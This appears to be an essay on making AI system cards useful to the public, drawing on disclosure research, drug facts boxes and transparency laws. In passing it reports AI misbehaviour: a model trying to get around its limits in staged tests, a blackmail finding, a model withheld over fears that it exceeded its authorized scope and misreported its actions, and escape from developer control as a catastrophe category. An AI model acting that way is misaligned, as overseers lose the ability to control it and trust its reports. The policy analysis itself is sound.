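In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined 18 policies that make organizations publish facts about themselves, from nutrition labels to school report cards. They found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. When such a policy works, people notice the information while making a choice, and some choose differently. The organization sees this change and improves in response. Fung and colleagues describe information that works as "embedded" in the decisions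 of both the people who use it and the organization that publishes it.

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known success of disclosure policies. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest inspection where customers would see it as they decided whether to go in. Customers had not measurably responded to hygiene scores before then. Once the grades were posted, an A raised a restaurant's revenue by about 5%, and inspection scores also rose by about 5%. Fung, Graham and Weil rated the grades highly effective because they were so simple, and Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* calls them the "poster child" of this kind of policy.

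The case for restaurant grades has since weakened. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies among inspectors in New York. The best evidence that grades made people healthier was an estimate that they had cut hospital stays for food poisoning by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reported in 2019 that this result did not hold up with better data. A salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so cases would have fallen afterwards anyway. The grades may have changed how restaurants behaved at inspections more than they changed how many customers fell ill.

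Several things limit how much system cards can help users make decisions. Developers publish them on launch day, but users decide weeks later, in a settings menu, what access to give an agent. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested warnings that appear while someone is using a chatbot, offers some evidence that timing matters. Participants became more careful about individual answers, though their overall trust hardly changed. Customers may also have no real alternative, a problem that The American Prospect raised in its review of *Full Disclosure*. All the leading companies sell highly capable models, and an employer often picks the software. AI developers also largely grade themselves, unlike restaurants, which county inspectors grade.

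The largest difference from restaurant grades is who gets hurt. Diners who ignore a C risk getting sick themselves, while subscribers who ignore a finding about biological weapons add almost nothing to their own risk, because the danger comes from other users and falls on everyone. Toxic releases, another of the 18 cases, are a closer match. The people living near a factory bear the harm and may never buy anything it makes, so publication has to work through politics, the press and the company's reputation.

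### The case against mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure fails across loans, medical consent, online contracts and much else, and that lawmakers should mostly give up on it. Lawmakers like it because it is cheap and offends almost nobody, but people dislike making complicated decisions, and many can't follow the text or the numbers. A single disclosure can be too long to absorb (overload), and people can face so many disclosures that even short ones go unread (accumulation). Simpler wording helps less than reformers hope because the decision itself is still complicated.

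System cards fit this description well, and people who leave them unread are using their time sensibly. At two minutes a page, the 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would take more than ten hours to read. In the email example above, a perfect answer to the right question was worth $80, so a reader who needed the whole card to find it would earn less than $8 an hour, and the next card would arrive within months.

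Defenders of disclosure reply that the public doesn't have to read system cards, because journalists, researchers and advocates read them on its behalf, and there is good evidence that they do. Reed and colleagues noticed progress in virology that OpenAI's reported scores didn't show, and Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic had not stated where its line for CB-2 was. Either finding could inform a citizen's vote or letter to a regulator, even if that citizen never read the card. Policymakers depend on such help too. Those whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways, because they have little time to piece technical results together.

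Ben-Shahar and Schneider could answer that good advisers don't need mandated disclosure. A consumer magazine tests washing machines itself instead of asking the maker for a report. The UK institute and Gray Swan work partly this way, and the argument is strong for released products. It fails for unreleased models and for models with their safeguards off, because outsiders can test those only if the company gives them access. Without that access, the developer's own account may be the only one available.

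The reply has its own weakness, because intermediaries are a small group with their own incentives. Many of the sceptics of Mythos Preview relied on the same experiment by Fort, and outlets that depend on clicks gain more from reporting blackmail than from reporting confidence intervals. On balance, Ben-Shahar and Schneider seem right that system cards can't work as consumer labels. The cards work better as evidence for specialists, so how much the public gains depends on how accurately specialists and reporters pass on that evidence.

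### What the law makes companies publish

Until recently, companies decided for themselves whether to publish a system card. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places additional requirements on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

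| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |
| Made public | A safety framework, and a report with each new or substantially changed model | A framework and reports, closely following California's law | Summaries of the framework and of each model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
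| May be withheld | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar material | Commercially sensitive details, and anything that would undermine safeguards |
| Goes to officials | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | The full framework and model reports |

In California, the report that accompanies a model must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions. Larger developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A company can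 meet the requirement with a system card. It can remove protected details, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

The EU code gives the public less information. Companies send their full reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and they needn't publish even a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

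These laws are more useful to voters than to users. They focus on catastrophic risks, so they don't generally require a company to publish how often strangers can hijack its email agent, which is probably the most useful figure for someone choosing one. California requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, which gives citizens some basis for asking where those thresholds are. But only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, so a citizen who notices a missing report has to persuade that office to act.

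Citizens also can't see the most important information about internal models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models, but the state's public records law doesn't cover these summaries. When Axios reported in November that employees feared their companies' unreleased models, Californians could not have checked the story against them. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly report that combines and anonymizes the details of serious incidents.

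## How to write a finding so that the public can use it

Most people who hear about a dangerous capability get only someone else's summary of a sentence or two. Medical researchers have spent decades testing how to write such summaries, because patients also have to make choices based on trials they will never read.

### Trials of the drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, three American physicians, developed the *drug facts box*, a one-page table that lists a drug's rates of benefit and harm next to those for a placebo or a rival drug. In *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009), they reported two randomized trials of it. They recruited adults aged 35 to 70 by dialling random telephone numbers and gave each person two real drug advertisements. For a randomly chosen group, they replaced the small print with facts boxes.

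In the first trial, 231 people compared two heartburn drugs. In the second, 219 people read about two drugs that help prevent heart attacks and strokes, one of them a statin.

| What participants did | With the box | With the small print |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized that one heartburn drug worked much better | 70% | 8% |
| Recognized that the two had similar side effects | 80% | 38% |
| Chose the better heartburn drug for themselves | 68% | 31% |
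| Stated correctly how much the statin reduced risk | 72% | 9% |

The third row matters most because it shows that the box changed what people would choose as well as what they knew. Most people who got the small print overestimated the statin's benefit, many by a factor of ten or more.

However, this comparison overstates the effect of the layout. *Risk communication in tables versus text* points out that most studies of fact boxes gave the control group different information, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the table rather than its contents. The same is true here, because the small print lacked the box's figures on benefit. Putting a system card's results into a neat table may therefore achieve little unless the writer also chooses the right results.

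The wider evidence is encouraging but limited. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review that Woloshin co-wrote, concludes that most consumers can understand numbers in this form. It reproduces the box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, which shows the rate of brain swelling or bleeding beside the finding that the drug had no meaningful benefit over placebo in the two main trials. But *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that a guideline on health information made no clear recommendation on fact boxes because it could include only two small trials of them.

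The comparison figure in the box also helps readers judge whether the chatbot made a difference. If a leaflet lists headaches as a side effect, readers can't tell whether the drug causes them unless they know how many people on a placebo had headaches. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* describes a search of more than 5,600 publications that found no earlier research on whether leaflet readers understand this. A report that people with a chatbot wrote good plans for a weapon has the same defect if it leaves out how well people did without the chatbot.

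### Numbers and their denominators

*Words or numbers?* reviewed ten randomized studies that gave people leaflets differing only in whether they described the risk of side effects in words or in figures, and favoured figures. In a British trial, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told some people that constipation was a "common" side effect of a statin and gave others the rate, 2.5%. On average, people who read the word put the risk at 34%, while those who read the figure put it at 8%, which was still too high but much closer to the true rate.

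Anthropic uses many words of degree in its system cards. It calls the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" and says that one model differed "only modestly" from another. A writer should print the figure behind the word if they can find it, and otherwise attribute the word to the company.

A figure also needs a denominator, which should be the same throughout. In 1997, the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi found that people rated a disease that kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 of every 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly.

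Anthropic (2026) gives a good example of a usable finding on its Transparency Hub, a web page of plain-language summaries. It reports that attackers who hid instructions on a computer screen succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts, compared with five for Claude Opus 5, and adds that chance could explain the difference. Writing only that successful attacks fell by 60% would have been accurate but almost useless to readers, because it would have left out how few attacks succeeded and that the drop could be due to chance.

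Relative figures like that still reach the public. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits "about 85% less often" than two earlier models. On the hub, Anthropic gives the new rate as 1.5% of test cases, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 10%. "In 1.5 of every 100 staged cases, down from about 10" is slightly longer but gives readers the scale. The word "staged" is needed because Anthropic designed the cases to tempt the model.

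Writers sometimes leave out a margin of error because they fear readers will distrust the result. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings about uncertainty lowered it more.

### O'Neill's test

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that publishing more information does not by itself give people a reason to trust anyone. She wants people to trust those who deserve it, which requires information they can find (*accessible*), understand (*intelligible*), apply to their own purposes (*usable*) and check (*assessable*).

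System cards are accessible, since anyone can download them. Good journalism can make their findings intelligible, and the previous section dealt with use. Writers most often neglect the fourth condition, which is that readers can check the finding. A sceptical reader has no way to check even a well-written paragraph if it gives no date, model version or named tester.

### How framing shifts opinion about AI

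Experiments on AI and public opinion have mostly measured how wording changes people's concern or their support for action, rather than whether people understand what they read.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Those headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is some reassurance for reporters who fear that covering biological weapons will distract readers from everything else.

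*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. The researchers, who work for campaigning and policy organizations, wanted to know what would move people to act. Their result may help a campaigner choose a subject, but a reporter who followed it would stop covering biological weapons and write about chatbots and teenagers, regardless of what the latest system card contained.

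FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. The institute compared people who read a short message about AI and bias with people who read nothing, so an effect could come from reading anything about AI. It did measure understanding in a pilot with 250 people. They did better on questions about AI after reading a one-sentence definition, and 21% said their understanding had changed. Two of the definitions also made people less inclined to think of AI as conscious. But everyone in the pilot read a definition and answered the same questions twice, so practice may explain part of the gain.

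None of these experiments used a finding about a dangerous capability, so they don't show whether readers can tell a precaution from a proven ability or a staged test from an attack, or which wording would help them.

### A one-page summary, filled in for Claude Opus 5.5

A summary of a dangerous capability finding needs ten entries. The idea of showing a result next to a baseline comes from the facts box, and the entry for uncertainty comes from the research on numbers. To meet O'Neill's fourth condition, the summary must name whoever checked the finding and explain what would change the verdict. The other entries address common misreadings in news coverage, such as mistaking a model without safeguards for the product on sale.

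Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The entries below draw on Anthropic's executive summary of its system card and the Anthropic hub, the two short accounts a hurried reader is most likely to see. *Not given* marks information missing from both.

| Entry | Claude Opus 5.5: chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|
| The finding in a sentence | Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons (CB-1), but judges that it can't stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones (CB-2). |
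| What Anthropic tested, and on whom | The model without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. Experts probed it for dangerous abilities. *Not given:* how many people took part and what training they had. |
| Result against a baseline | About the same as Claude Mythos 5.1, with the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. *Not given:* any score, or how people did without AI. |
| Uncertainty | CB-1 is a cautious assumption based on similar models. *Not given:* a range, or a level of confidence in either verdict. |
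| Safeguards in place | Classifiers that screen requests as they arrive, and limits on biology research that could serve harmful as well as useful ends. |
| Who checked | Anthropic made the judgment. *Not given:* any outside organization that checked it. |
| What changed since the last model | Opus 5 received the same two verdicts. The safeguards on Opus 5.5 are broader. |
| What the company did | Released the model to the public with the biology safeguards it uses for Fable 5.1. |
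| What the finding does not show | *Not given*, so the writer has to supply it: that anyone has made a weapon with the model, that an ordinary customer can get this help, or how likely an attack is. |
| What would change the verdict | Anthropic names three weaknesses: the model had few new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research after relying on abstracts, and made errors that non-experts missed. *Not given:* how much it would have to improve. |

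Six of the ten entries have a gap. A writer should search the body of the card before publishing "not reported", because a detail missing from a summary is often there.

Anthropic could fill in the last entry, as it does for AI research on the same hub. It reports that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from its engineers' real problems, and that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, so readers can see how far the model is from that level. Biology is harder to reduce to one score, but Anthropic could still state what its experts would need to see.

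The entry on outside checks is easy to get wrong. Anthropic says in its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), that external evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release. METR (2026) studied only whether the model was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and it did not set out to verify compliance with any company threshold. A reader of the launch post could easily assume that the evaluators had confirmed the biology verdict.

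Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 largely by comparison with Mythos 5.1, so any flaw in the decision that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 would carry over to Opus 5.5. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examines that decision from outside the company. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May. MCNAIR encourages Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger studies with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

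"What changed" also takes care to write. The verdicts on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 match, yet Anthropic gave only the newer model the broader safeguards. When Opus 5 came out, thezvi asked in *Claude Opus 5* why Fable needed stricter biology filters if Opus 5 did not. Part of the answer seems to be that ability can grow a good deal between two thresholds. A summary containing only "CB-1 yes, CB-2 no" would leave out both the growth and Anthropic's response to it.

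Even "the same safeguards as Fable 5" needs a date, because those safeguards have changed. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, so as to block fewer harmless questions, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Someone relying on a June article would describe much stricter safeguards.

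### Two headlines

The first of these headlines is misleading and the second is accurate:

- "New Claude can build bioweapons, Anthropic admits"
- "Anthropic limits biology help from new Claude as a weapons precaution"

"Can build" is wrong because CB-1 concerns help for a person, who would still need materials, a laboratory and some skill. "Admits" makes a precaution sound like a confession. The headline also suggests that any subscriber could get the help, although Anthropic blocks such requests in the public version.

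The accurate headline starts with something the company did, which readers can confirm, and they can judge from the word "precaution" how firm the finding is. It is 20 characters longer and duller. It also omits the verdict on new weapons, so the line underneath should include it: "Company judges Opus 5.5 unable to replace the experts needed to develop new weapons." An editor who put only that verdict in the headline would mislead readers in the other direction, because they would not learn about the help with known weapons.

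The distinction became more pressing in the same month, when CBS News published *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, a story about actual users. The headline is carefully worded, attributing the claim to Anthropic and calling the weapons work "possible". Someone who had seen that story and then read "New Claude can build bioweapons" could reasonably think the scientists had succeeded.

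Press coverage can also leave out a finding altogether. The day after the launch, Help Net Security covered the price, the speed, the biology safeguards and a programme for researchers whose work those safeguards impede. It did not mention the finding that explains why the safeguards exist.

### Who could write the summary

The developer could produce such a page fastest, since it has the data and could publish the page along with the card. Anthropic's hub is already close to this. Its entry on novel weapons gives the verdict and the reasons in a few plain sentences and explains that the tests ran without product safeguards. But the company decides what to leave out, and for Opus 5.5 it left out nearly all the numbers on biology.

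Outside evaluators have less reason to flatter a model than its developer does. Every summary of a test could start by stating how independent the evaluator was and what limits it worked under, as METR's summary for Opus 5.5 does. METR says that Anthropic did not pay for the work, and that METR wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR approved it. METR also states that it had access to the model for 10 business days and lists what it did not assess.

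Evaluators tend to write for each other. SecureBio reported that a pre-release model beat every other model it had tested on its virology benchmark, and it adjusted other comparisons because two rival models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. That adjustment is good practice, but a newspaper reader would still need someone to explain whether a high score on virology questions makes an attack more likely.

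Regulators could require the same ten entries from every company, which would make omissions obvious. They also see material the public doesn't, such as the full reports companies send to the EU's AI Office. The history of the drug facts box suggests that introducing such a requirement could take a long time. In 2010, the US Congress told the health department to consider requiring such boxes in drug advertising, and the department replied that it needed more research.

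Until then, intermediaries do much of this work. The Science Media Centre, a British charity, gathers comments from scientists and sends them to journalists while a story is still news. On 29 September 2026, it published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, about OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was concerned about whether the model stayed within its authorized scope and accurately reported what it had done.

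Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorization. His own reading was that having a goal does not give a system permission to take every action that might help achieve it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, called the risk to public safety real but said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Both researchers described limits of the evidence in terms that reporters on a deadline could use.

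Barez saw momentum for a slowdown, but Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought that slowing down was irrelevant and that governments should set enforceable rules.

Still, the experts could fill very few of the ten entries. OpenAI had published no card for the unreleased model, so they had no test design or failure rate to work from, and much of their comment was opinion about policy. Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is easy to picture, but the public had no failure rate for the model like the one a carmaker would have for its brakes. Expert comment is most useful when the experts have a document to read, so a centre like this could do more by asking two or three specialists to fill in the page as soon as a card comes out.

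Reporters can also do part of the job themselves. The guide for journalists issued with Evaluation Cards, the database of published AI test results, describes a "3-minute fact-check" of a company's claim:

1. Find the model's page.
2. See whether the developer or an outsider reported the score.
3. See how much of the test the record documents. One example shows 14 of 39 details, or 36%.
4. Check whether the scores in a comparison come from the same kind of test.
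5. Check whether anyone has reported a test of the area in question at all.

The guide also suggests replacements for common phrases. Instead of "Model X is the safest", a reporter could write that the model has the highest self-reported score on a named benchmark and that the database holds no independent results. The guide warns that a blank means "not reported", not zero.

Reporters should treat the fifth step with caution when they cover dangerous capabilities. According to the guide, if a safety claim has no test behind it, "the absence is your story". But the database doesn't cover companies' private biology tests, so a reporter who finds no test there has reason to ask the company about it before treating the absence as the story.

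### Objections to a one-page summary

A clear account of a biological finding could help attackers, as some officials and companies will worry, if it named the steps at which a model is most useful. None of the ten entries requires that. Neither the sentence "Experts scored the plans 3 out of 10" nor the number of participants would help a terrorist. Companies already decide what they can publish, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the scope of its redactions. If a detail is too dangerous to print, the company can say in the entry that it withheld the detail and name an outside body that has seen it.

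The same report has a section on how Anthropic changed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. A writer comparing the verdicts on two models therefore has to check that "CB-2" meant the same thing in both.

Selective emphasis is harder to deal with. Anthropic says in its launch post that Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model to date on its automated behavioural audit. In the card's executive summary, it reports that when tested as an agent without production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. On the hub's figures, it refused 81% of harmful coding requests, compared with 88.5% for Mythos 5.1. Both claims can be true, and a summary could include only one of them and still be accurate. A fixed set of entries helps within a topic but doesn't determine which topics get a page. To address that, companies would have to publish a page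 for every category of danger at every release, even when the results are dull.

A single page may also make a judgment look like a measurement. The verdict that Opus 5.5 "can't stand in for experts" rests on the opinions of some specialists who worked with it, but in a table it looks like a laboratory result. The entries for uncertainty and for what the finding does not show are meant to prevent this, but they may not be enough.

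Researchers could test whether a summary helps readers by giving one group the relevant paragraph of a system card and another group the same content as a one-page summary. Keeping the content the same would avoid the weakness in the facts-box studies. Researchers could then ask both groups whether the model had helped anyone make a weapon, whether a customer could get such help, and who had made the judgment. A polling firm could run the experiment in a week, and about 390 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 60%.

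A reporter with an hour and a 300-page card won't fill in ten entries. Companies could help by giving reporters the summary a day or two before launch, on condition that they hold the story until then. Without that extra time, it makes sense to start with the finding, the safeguards and what the finding does not show, because those three prevent the worst misunderstandings. They should go near the top of the story, since editors short of space tend to cut from the bottom, where reporters usually put the caveats.
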